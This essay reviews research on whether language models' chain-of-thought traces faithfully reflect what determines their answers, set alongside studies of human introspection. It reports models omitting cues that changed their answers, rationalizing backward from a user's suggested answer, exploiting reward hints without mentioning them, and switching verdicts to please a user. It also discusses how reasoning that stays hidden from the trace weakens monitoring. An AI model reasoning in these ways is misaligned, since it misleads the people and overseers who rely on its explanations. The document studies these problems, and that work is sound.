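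Some text is hard to predict without working something out. To predict the number after "204 + 443 =", a model has to compute or remember 647 before it writes anything. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes training ever better predictors as the main source of the intelligence that other methods harness.

Perplexity has also begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for its own code. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. If these are natural logarithms, the yearly drop in perplexity grew from about 2% to about 14%.

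*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), posted on LessWrong on December 5, collects further evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, the post estimates that without a chain of thought, OpenAI's internal model can do tasks that take a human 25 minutes, with error bars from 15 to 50. If the trend continues, models would manage hour-long tasks without visible reasoning by 2027.

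Going from three minutes to 25 minutes takes about three doublings, which would take three years at the rate Ward and colleagues found, yet GPT-5.5 is less than a year old. Part of the gap may come from comparing a public model with an internal one on different tasks. Architecture may matter too. According to Barlark, draganover compared Astra with a trend fitted only to earlier models. Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. These results would fit the reports of looping, though Astra probably differs from its predecessors in other ways.

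The jump may also be smaller than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 software tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If this also holds for answers without reasoning, a modest improvement could move a model from 3 minutes to 25, but the next tenfold increase would be much harder.

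As models get better at solving tasks without chain of thought, they need to write out their reasoning on fewer tasks. Emmons and colleagues expect the most informative traces on the tasks that still require written reasoning. On the other tasks, whether the model deliberated depends partly on how we define deliberation.

### If deliberation is the written trace

Under a narrow definition, a model's deliberation is only its written trace. A model that gives a person's age as 31 without first writing any reasoning hasn't deliberated in this sense, however much its layers computed. If a model had already worked out the answer before its trace began, deliberation didn't settle the answer unless the trace could have changed it.

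One argument for this reading comes from the architecture. Once an ordinary model has written down an intermediate result, it can process that result again from the lowest layer up, and check it, compare it with something else or reject it. Agentialists like Burge care a great deal about this ability to review one's own thoughts.

A written step also has a fairly definite meaning. If a model writes that the traveler should take a direct train because their suitcase is heavy, anyone can ask whether the suitcase is heavy and whether that is a good reason. Before asking the same questions about an activation, a researcher has to work out what it represents, and earlier experiments showed that probes can easily mislead. Written traces are therefore easier to study, but that doesn't make unwritten computation any less like deliberation.

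Looped models weaken the argument from architecture. They send results back through the same layers before putting them into words, so if deliberation requires re-examining one's own conclusions, a looped model could in principle deliberate without writing. The reports about Astra suggest only a modest step in that direction. Still, a definition of deliberation shouldn't depend on how many times a model reuses its layers.

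The narrow reading also counts text that does no weighing as deliberation. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. The replacement traces might look like deliberation, but the model can't have relied on their being correct. A supporter of the narrow reading could count only written steps whose meaning affects the answer, but then the weighing is what makes the text deliberation, and it is unclear why weighing without text shouldn't count too. A person who adds 204 and 443 in their head is working out the sum just as much as someone who does it on paper.

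### If deliberation is any weighing of considerations

Deliberation, in a broad sense, is any process that weighs the considerations, whether or not it is written down. Suppose a user with a heavy suitcase asks which of two trains to take. The model recommends a slower, direct train over a faster one that requires a change, and its trace includes praise for the direct train's quiet carriages. Researchers then remove the quiet carriages from the question, and the model still recommends the direct train. When they remove the suitcase instead, it recommends the faster one.

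The suitcase is a good reason to avoid changing trains, and it seems to have determined the answer. On the wide reading, the verdict meets the causal condition and may well meet the rational condition, but the reason written in the trace is the wrong one. On the narrow reading, the verdict fails the causal condition if the model would have recommended the direct train whatever its trace contained.

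Researchers can directly test whether a verdict depends on written deliberation by editing the trace. If the verdict doesn't change, it may still depend on unwritten deliberation, which they can test by changing the considerations in the question.

The main objection to the wide reading is that it may count too much as deliberation. A bank's scoring formula multiplies an applicant's income and debts by fixed numbers and adds the results. This is almost literally weighing, and the score depends on relevant facts, but few people would say the formula deliberates. Supporters of the wide reading need to explain how unwritten weighing differs from applying a fixed rule and from remembering an answer.

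### Telling weighing from recall and reflex

A time horizon can't show whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it, because it measures how long a task takes a person. A model may not need to work out a problem that takes a person 25 minutes if it remembers the answer. Kambhampati suspects that much of what reasoning models do is "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

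Researchers can test for recall by changing a familiar question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In the train example, the model might have learned from thousands of travel tips that people with heavy luggage should take direct trains. If the user adds that the direct train arrives after their meeting, a model that only recalls the tip will still recommend that train, while one that weighs the considerations should switch. The researchers would have to make the model name a train immediately, so that it couldn't do the weighing in writing.

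A reflex is a response to one feature of the question regardless of the rest. For example, the word "suitcase" might push the model toward direct trains in every context. A researcher could test for this by keeping the suitcase but removing its relevance, perhaps by adding that a friend will meet the user where they change trains and carry it. The suitcase should then count for much less if the model treats its weight as a reason, but just as much as before if the model responds only to the word. This applies the test for the rational condition to unwritten reasoning.

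The bank's formula would fail a test like this unless its designers had included a term for the new fact. A model could pass a few such tests because it had learned those combinations of facts, so the researcher would need to test many unfamiliar combinations. Even if the model passed those tests, it might be retrieving a general pattern and fitting it to the case, as Kambhampati suggests. But if the pattern makes each fact count according to its relevance, the model is weighing the facts in at least one ordinary sense, wherever it learned to do so.

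The time a model takes may also be a clue to how it reaches an answer. Gilpin (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied reasoning models on Sudoku, mazes, visual puzzles and logic problems. The models' reasoning slowed down on hard problems because it became trapped for long periods near solutions that were almost correct. This doesn't look like recall, since a model that had remembered the solution would be unlikely to linger near a wrong one. The slowdown is weaker evidence that the models were weighing reasons, because Gilpin attributes it to the difficulty of the problem, and a mechanical search might slow down in the same way.

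### Whether the thinker needs access to the weighing

Even if a model weighs considerations without writing them down, it may not be able to identify which ones affected its answer. For example, the model that recommended the direct train because of the suitcase gave the quiet carriages as its reason.

Agentialists have some reason to require that a person have access to the reasons that convinced her. Without it, her belief would seem to have simply arrived, and she would find it hard to criticize. A traveler who knows she chose a train because of her suitcase can reconsider when she decides to leave it at home. If she mistakenly thinks she chose the train for its quiet carriages, she may see no need to reconsider.

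But transparency doesn't require a thinker to observe how she weighs considerations. Evans's woman thinks about armies and alliances and concludes that there won't be a war. She may not know how much more the alliances counted than the armies, and agentialists don't require her to know. She only needs to hold the conclusion as her answer to the question, based on considerations she takes to support it. Being able to say which considerations those were is a further ability, and her authority about what she believes may not depend on it.

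A model's word might likewise be good evidence of what it recommends but poor evidence of why. Suppose a model recommends the direct train without writing any reasoning, and the user then mentions that the suitcase is empty. If the model switches to the faster train, the weight of the suitcase can guide its recommendation even though it never wrote that reason down. If it then explains that it switched because the faster train has quieter carriages, it has responded to the relevant reason but reported a different one.

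Gertler separates deciding from knowing what one has decided, which allows for such a case. Boyle would probably object, since he thinks that a believer endorses her beliefs self-consciously, and a model that consistently misidentifies its reasons may not be endorsing anything on the basis of those reasons. His objection is about whether the verdict belongs to the model the way a belief belongs to a person. Even if he is right, unwritten weighing may still have settled which train the model recommended.

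## Influences on the answer that the reasoning leaves out

The example of a model that chose a train because of a suitcase but gave the quiet carriages as its reason is invented. Since 2023, researchers have found similar omissions in real models, mostly by asking the same question with and without a cue, which is a feature of the prompt that pushes a model toward one answer but isn't a good reason to choose it. They keep the cases where adding the cue changes the answer to the one it favors, then count how many of the reasoning traces mention the cue.

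In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked a model which culture of temple-mound builders lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly chose the Mississippian culture, but switched to the Hohokam when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favored that answer. In one response, it wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it linked the Hohokam with the temple mounds and never mentioned the professor.

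Suppose researchers add a cue to 500 questions, and the model switches its answer to the option the cue favors on 100 of them. If 60 of those 100 traces mention the cue, the mention rate is 60%. The other 400 questions don't count, even if the model discussed the cue at length and rejected it. Chua and Evans found that models change 1 to 5% of their answers for no apparent reason, so some of the 100 switches may be accidents. If 10 were accidents and none of those 10 traces mentioned the cue, the mention rate for the remaining 90 is 67%.

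### How often models mention the cue

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they found that features such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention those features. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

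Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary ones. They counted a response as mentioning the cue only if it indicated that the cue had changed the model's choice, not if it just repeated the cue.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
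| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An earlier answer planted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, mentioned the professor in 7% of cases, compared with R1's 59%. But the gap between reasoning and ordinary models depends on the cue. When the user doubted the first answer and asked "Are you sure?", every model mentioned this in close to 0% of cases.

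Chua and Evans suspect that training explains much of the gap. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model that scores the whole response, and a response that defers to a professor looks worse than one that confidently argues for the same answer. When they used GPT-4o as the reward model, it strongly preferred responses that hid the cue. R1's training mostly rewarded correct answers, so it put less pressure on the model to leave cues out of its reasoning. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was a stand-in for the reward models developers actually use.

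Young's *Lie to Me* tests 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, with cues that always favored a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace treated the cue as a reason for the answer. Traces did so for 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a cue had changed, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't reliably have higher rates.

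The models were least likely to acknowledge a claim that they had given the same answer before (35.5%) or a professor's opinion (53.9%). They were most likely to acknowledge what an automated grader expected (77.7%) or an answer from a stolen key (79.4%). Young suggests that safety training makes models more likely to discuss cues that involve cheating. The wording may also have contributed, because the prompt with the stolen answer included an explicit instruction to use it.

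Young also searched the traces and the final responses that users see for words that refer to the cue, such as "professor". GPT-OSS 120B used such words in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its final responses. Across all 12 models, the averages were about 87.5% for traces and 28.6% for final responses. Young calls this suppression, but the prompts asked for exactly one answer, so the final responses may have been too short to mention the cue. Either way, someone who sees only the final response learns much less about the cue than someone who reads the trace.

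### What counts as a mention

R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young used more explicit cues and possibly a newer version of the model, but the choice of grader can also change the result a great deal. In Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three graders assessed the same 10,276 traces. Claude Sonnet 4 counted 69.7% as faithful, a keyword search counted 74.4%, and a combined grader, which passed traces without a keyword match to a panel of three language models, counted 82.6%.

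Most of the disagreement concerned cues that apply social pressure. On the professor cue, the combined grader approved 97.3% of the traces and Sonnet 53.9%. Both approved 1,095 traces and both rejected 54, while the combined grader alone approved 883 and Sonnet alone approved 2. They therefore agreed on 56.5% of the traces. Given how many traces each approved, chance would produce agreement on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement two graders achieve:

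κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

Suppose a model writes that a professor favors B, says it will work through the question itself, and then argues for B. The keyword search counts this as faithful because the word "professor" appears. Sonnet may reject it because the model doesn't present the professor's view as a reason for its answer. Sonnet's criterion matters more here, because a reader of the trace would think the professor had made no difference, even though the model chose another option when he wasn't mentioned. But Young didn't check any of the graders against human labels, so Sonnet's figures aren't necessarily right.

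The choice of grader can also change which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the combined grader and seventh with Sonnet. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes the rankings as stable across the two graders, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

### Omissions that nobody planted

Cues like these are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unmentioned influences without adding any of their own. They asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has contradicted itself.

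In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In one of them, it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. In one response to this second question, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

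In their main test, Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general leaning toward yes or no on questions of that kind. For example, if yes is the right answer to one question and a model answers yes nine times out of ten to it and eight times out of ten to its reverse, its accuracy is 90% on the first and 20% on the reverse. That 70-point gap meets the first condition.

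| Model | Flagged pairs | Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
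| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed their filter for ambiguous questions and still judged 2% of them ambiguous. Nine of the 16 entries had less than 2% of their pairs flagged, so ambiguity could in principle account for all of those flagged pairs, though it probably doesn't, since an ambiguous pair would also have to produce lopsided answers to be flagged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose when it could think for longer, partly because it stopped declining questions it couldn't answer and made up facts to answer them.

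Arcuschin and colleagues call these cases post-hoc rationalization, but acknowledge that they haven't established the causal relationship. Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reach a different answer by reasoning from those facts rather than rationalizing. In a typical model, 52% of the flagged pairs involved inconsistent facts but no change of argument. In another 18%, the model used the same facts for both questions but switched arguments, as Gemini did. Differences in recall can't explain these switches.

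They also found answers that the written argument doesn't support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, was asked to find every exponent n for which an equation has solutions in positive integers. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 up. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct. People also base beliefs on bad arguments, so a bad argument doesn't prove that the answer came from somewhere else. But when the strongest models later assessed such steps in their own work, they classed them as clearly illogical, which makes it less likely that those arguments produced the answers.

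Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for influences that models don't mention when deciding on applications for jobs, loans and university places. A language model read a few applications and suggested features that might matter. For each feature, the researchers generated two versions of many applications, one with it and one without. They counted the feature as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model making the decisions cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

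Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants who belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable when it rejected him and as outweighed by his creditworthiness when it approved him. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In the hiring task, several models favored women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans by about three to five points.

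A single changed decision is weaker evidence than these averages. Suppose that, out of 2,500 pairs of loan applications, the model approves only the version that mentions the religion in 200 pairs and only the other version in 108. The difference is 92, or 3.7% of the pairs. But small changes of wording probably flipped the 108 decisions, and they probably flipped a similar number the other way, so religion may have made the difference in only about half of the 200. In the rest, religion didn't change the decision, so a trace that doesn't mention it leaves nothing out.

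### Working backward from a suggested answer

Researchers at Anthropic have also looked for such influences in a model's internal computation. Their method, circuit tracing, graphs the features active on a particular prompt and how they affect one another and the output. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with a wrong hint, it produced a plausible argument designed to agree with the user.

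*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes a prompt that gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the expected solution to a problem and asked the model to double-check it. The written reasoning defended that solution, but the graph showed that the model had worked backward from it instead of trying to solve the problem. Without a suggested solution, the model described using a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

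Suppose the last step of a problem is to multiply an intermediate result by 5, and the user expects 20. A model working backward would divide 20 by 5, write that the earlier steps give 4, and then multiply 4 by 5 to get 20. If a researcher changed the 4 to a 3, the model might answer 15. The answer would then seem to depend on the reasoning, although the model wrote 4 only because it led to 20. Editing a trace can therefore miss a case like this, while the graph shows where the 4 came from. The researchers left open whether their methods could reliably find such cases in ordinary use.

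### Three routes from a cue to an answer

A cue may determine the answer directly, and the model then writes a trace to fit it. Suppose the professor's remark makes the model favor the ribosome in the powerhouse question, and it would answer "ribosome" whatever its trace said about protein synthesis. That answer fails the causal condition, as the detached juror's verdict does. It also fails the rational condition if the model would follow the professor's name regardless of how reliable his opinion was.

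Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, report results that fit this route. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and used only traces that didn't mention the cue. A probe applied before the model wrote anything and GPT-5 nano, after reading the whole trace, were about equally good at predicting whether the cue would change the model's answer. The option the cue favored was readable at the start of the trace, almost unreadable in the middle, and readable again near the end, even when the model didn't choose it. The model seems to return to the cue as it approaches its answer.

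However, these results don't show that the cue had fixed the answer. A model is easier to sway when it is unsure about a question, so the probe may have detected uncertainty rather than a choice. Even if the favored option can't be decoded from one token in the middle of the trace, the model can still attend to it in the prompt.

A cue in the prompt may instead bias the reasoning, which then settles the answer. The clearest evidence comes from Macar and colleagues, who transplanted reasoning traces influenced by a professor into prompts that didn't mention him and found that the influence carried over. An answer reached this way meets the causal condition, since a different trace would have led to a different answer.

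Whether a model's answer meets the rational condition depends on how the model would respond to the considerations that the cue kept out. A juror who hears only the prosecution's witnesses may weigh their testimony properly and convict because of it. If she would acquit on hearing a sound alibi, her verdict still responds to reasons. The model that wrote 4 to reach 20 is in a worse position. Its answer may follow from its text, but if someone corrected the 4, it might just produce another figure that led to 20.

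The remaining possibility is that the model weighs the cue as evidence but doesn't report it. A Stanford professor's opinion is some evidence about an exam question, and a person who was unsure could reasonably defer to it on a hard question, though not on an easy one. If the model weighs the opinion in this way, its verdict may meet both conditions, as long as unwritten weighing counts as deliberation. The trace is then a false account of how the model reached a reasonable verdict, like the account given by the man who remembered Madrid but claimed to have worked it out.

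A researcher could keep the cue in the prompt but replace the model's reasoning with the trace it wrote without the cue. If the model still gives the cue's answer, the cue didn't need the written reasoning to influence the answer. This test wouldn't show whether the model was following the cue blindly or weighing it, but changing the cue's reliability could. For example, if the cue is a professor's suggested answer, the researcher could add that he is usually wrong about this subject, so his support for an option should count against it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried cues from reliably incorrect sources and found that models didn't treat them as strong evidence against an option. That suggests the models weren't weighing the source carefully, although they might just find this kind of inference hard.

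### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Fazl Barez and colleagues, in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), warn against relying on chain of thought to interpret a model without further checks. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such worries rest heavily on cue studies, which misclassify incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any account of it in a few sentences leaves things out.

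Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the usual result in three small instruction-tuned models, where at least 80% of the traces behind changed answers left out the cue. Replacing those traces with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also altered the model's weights so that it unlearned one written step, then asked for the answer without any trace. For Llama 3.2 3B, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in half or more of the traces they could test.

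The unlearning result suggests that these traces contained information the model used. But because the model answered without writing a trace, the result doesn't show that writing this information down settled the answer. It fits better with the traces being partly accurate accounts of computation the model does without writing it out.

In cue studies, the factor missing from the reasoning is one that changed the answer. Leaving it out isn't a falsehood, but it keeps the reader from understanding why the model answered as it did. Suppose a juror has four reasons to convict and would have acquitted without the fourth. If she gives only the other three, she hasn't lied, but her listener won't understand why she convicted.

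Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if a trace is merely incomplete, the model should sometimes mention the cue when it has more chances. They sampled up to 128 responses per question and kept the n responses that gave the cue's answer. If c of these mention the cue, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses does so is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. If two of 20 responses mention the cue, the chance that at least one of k chosen responses mentions it is 10% for k = 1 and 76% for k = 10. Under the professor cue, Gemma 3 4B got close to 90% at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. For all three models, more samples made little difference when the cue was an answer in the metadata or a black square.

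We'd expect an increase like this from any model that occasionally mentions the cue. If Gemma mentioned the professor in 13% of responses to every question, independently each time, the curve would reach 89% at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava recognize that they may be picking out the few favorable responses. They answer that chance alone should produce similar growth for every cue, whereas the metadata and black-square curves stayed nearly flat. But those curves would also be nearly flat if the model mentioned these cues in only one response in a thousand.

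A mention of the professor in the tenth trace also doesn't make the first trace more complete, because each response gives its own verdict. The judge that looked for mentions was unreliable too. By the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the cue did so, and it missed 69% of the real mentions. The results of the dots and unlearning tests held when the researchers repeated them on traces that contained no words from the cue. False alarms could still inflate faithful@k, since a larger sample gives the judge more chances to make one.

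Their best argument applies the mediation analysis from the first section to cued traces, which the model wrote with the cue but which don't mention it. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of giving the cue's answer when the cue is absent and the trace is one it wrote without the cue. If adding the cue but keeping that trace raises the chance to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If leaving out the cue but swapping in the cued trace raises the chance from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

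Under the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, so some of the professor's influence passed through the reasoning text even though the text didn't name him. The text often made the other options less likely as well as making his more likely. The direct effect was usually larger for the metadata cue, and the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer, so the model rationalizes it, while the squares are subtle enough for the reasoning to affect the answer.

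Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, behaved differently under the metadata cue. Its indirect effect was negative, meaning that the cued traces made the cue's answer less likely. Since the model had switched to that answer in these cases, the cue must have influenced it mainly by some path other than the traces.

Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving out the cue doesn't prove a trace unfaithful. They are right about the causal condition, because a trace can settle an answer without mentioning what shaped the trace. But a positive indirect effect isn't enough for the rational condition, because a trace that worked backward from the professor's answer would also produce one.

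### Training a model to report the cue

Hase and Potts trained models to write traces that reveal a cue's influence. In their method, the model answers a question with and without a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace from the run with the cue and predicts the answer from the run without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its own trace to make the cue's influence explicit, with up to ten attempts to get the simulator to predict correctly. Apart from a small constant, the training then minimizes:

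L = −R ln p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R ln(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here x is the prompt, r⁺ and y⁺ are the trace and answer that the training encourages, r⁻ and y⁻ are those it discourages, and R gives more weight to examples where the trace changed the simulator's prediction. A trace also counts as unfaithful if it says a cue influenced the answer when it didn't, so the model can't succeed by citing the cue every time.

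On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-OSS 120B's traces after training revealed the cue's influence in 87% of the cases where it had changed the answer, up from 12%. False alarms stayed below 3%. The improvement carried over to cues the training hadn't included. But a Qwen model hadn't learned to recognize influences on its answers in general. Its combined measure of hits and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect.

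The training changed the traces but mostly didn't change the answers. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving for the morning, and the prompt includes the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS 120B wrote that eating the donut was a minor matter, and answered no. After training, it wrote that this was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes. It then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion, and still answered no.

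Hase and Potts say that a model may rely on cues as much as before, because the training rewards it only for revealing them. But the text that reveals the cues comes before the answer, so it could now help produce it. A researcher could test this by deleting the sentence about adjusting to the user and letting the model answer. If the answer changed from no to yes, the deleted sentence would have become part of what settles the answer; otherwise, the training would have improved only the report.

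In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalized a model for unfaithful reasoning. The model's written reasoning appeared to comply, but its answers often did not causally depend on that reasoning.

The trained model may not need to look inside itself to report the user's influence on its answer. In the donut case, it can consider whether eating the donut was wrong, conclude that it was, and see that the user wants a different answer. The woman in Evans's example learns what she believes about a war in much the same way, by thinking about the war. But she holds the conclusion she reaches, whereas the model gives the opposite answer to please the user. The model's report may be accurate, and the model may even have decided what to say, but the fact that the user wants to hear "no" is not a reason to think that eating the donut was acceptable.

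## Whether people meet the same standard

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them, so they may not meet the agentialist standard either. Agentialists say that a person speaks with authority about her verdict only if she reached it through her own deliberation. But experiments suggest that people often reach a verdict first and come up with reasons afterwards. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people lack authority about what they think, so critics can argue that authority doesn't depend on deliberation. If they are right, a model's verdict shouldn't lose its authority just because the trace came too late to settle it.

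### Influences that people don't report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers suggested it.

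In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word association task. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all of the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide."

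Some of those explanations may have been right. Since 10% of students gave the target answer without the word pair, about half of those who gave it after learning the pair would probably have given it anyway. For the others, the pair may have worked by reminding them of a brand they knew from home.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by asking what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing what did. Such an explanation is accurate when the real cause is also a plausible one. But they admit they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in general. The stockings are also an unusual case because they didn't differ in quality, so people had no good reason to choose one over another.

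*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper could correctly report that she compared the four pairs and preferred the last, even if she didn't know why it looked best.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices between options that did differ. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of movies, with nine attributes listed for each option. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these reported weights and the weights that best explained their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

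Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned more for accurate estimates, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. This suggests participants weren't just inferring the weights from their own behavior. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

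The researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and participants could see every attribute. People may therefore know fairly well how they weigh the considerations in front of them, but not whether something irrelevant, such as position, has influenced them. Cue studies in models mostly test for irrelevant influences, so a low rate of mentioning the cues doesn't show that models do worse than people.

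### Defending a choice one didn't make

In these studies, people at least knew what they had chosen. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people always do. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

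Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps immediately, and at most 26% by any measure. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces they had chosen. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. The researchers call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

Choice blindness bears on the commitment condition because the participant's verdict no longer determines what she says. But she may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computerized version with 64 people, then told them about the swaps and asked them to identify the affected pairs. Participants correctly identified 65.5% of the swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Some had thought they had pressed the wrong key,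 while others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment and made up reasons to fit.

Most of that evidence comes from color photographs of varied scenes, where participants later identified 83% of the unreported swaps. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment, they identified 29%. Their pupils widened after unreported swaps of faces too. This suggests they registered something, but it doesn't show they knew they were defending the wrong choice.

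*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, also found that people noticed more than they first reported. Participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately, but 75% of participants had mentioned a problem by the time they answered a general question about the task. Choice blindness is probably real but less common than the original figures suggest.

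### Moral verdicts without reasons

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues studied verdicts that people kept even after running out of reasons. In an unpublished study from 2000, they interviewed people about stories such as one in which an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once. They use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When participants mentioned harm, the interviewer reminded them that none had occurred. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of participants said at first that the act was OK, and 32% said so by the end. Many of the others said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

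Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He thinks moral verdicts usually come from quick, often emotional intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support those verdicts. On this account, the participants who condemned Julie and Mark resemble a model that produces a justification for an answer it would have given whatever its trace contained.

Royzman and colleagues questioned whether the participants had really run out of reasons. They interviewed 28 students, and 21 condemned the act. None of the 21 changed their minds, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt that it was wrong. But when the researchers asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no. Many later explained that they had felt pressure to answer as if the story were harmless, so they had stopped giving bad consequences as a reason even though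 they still expected them.

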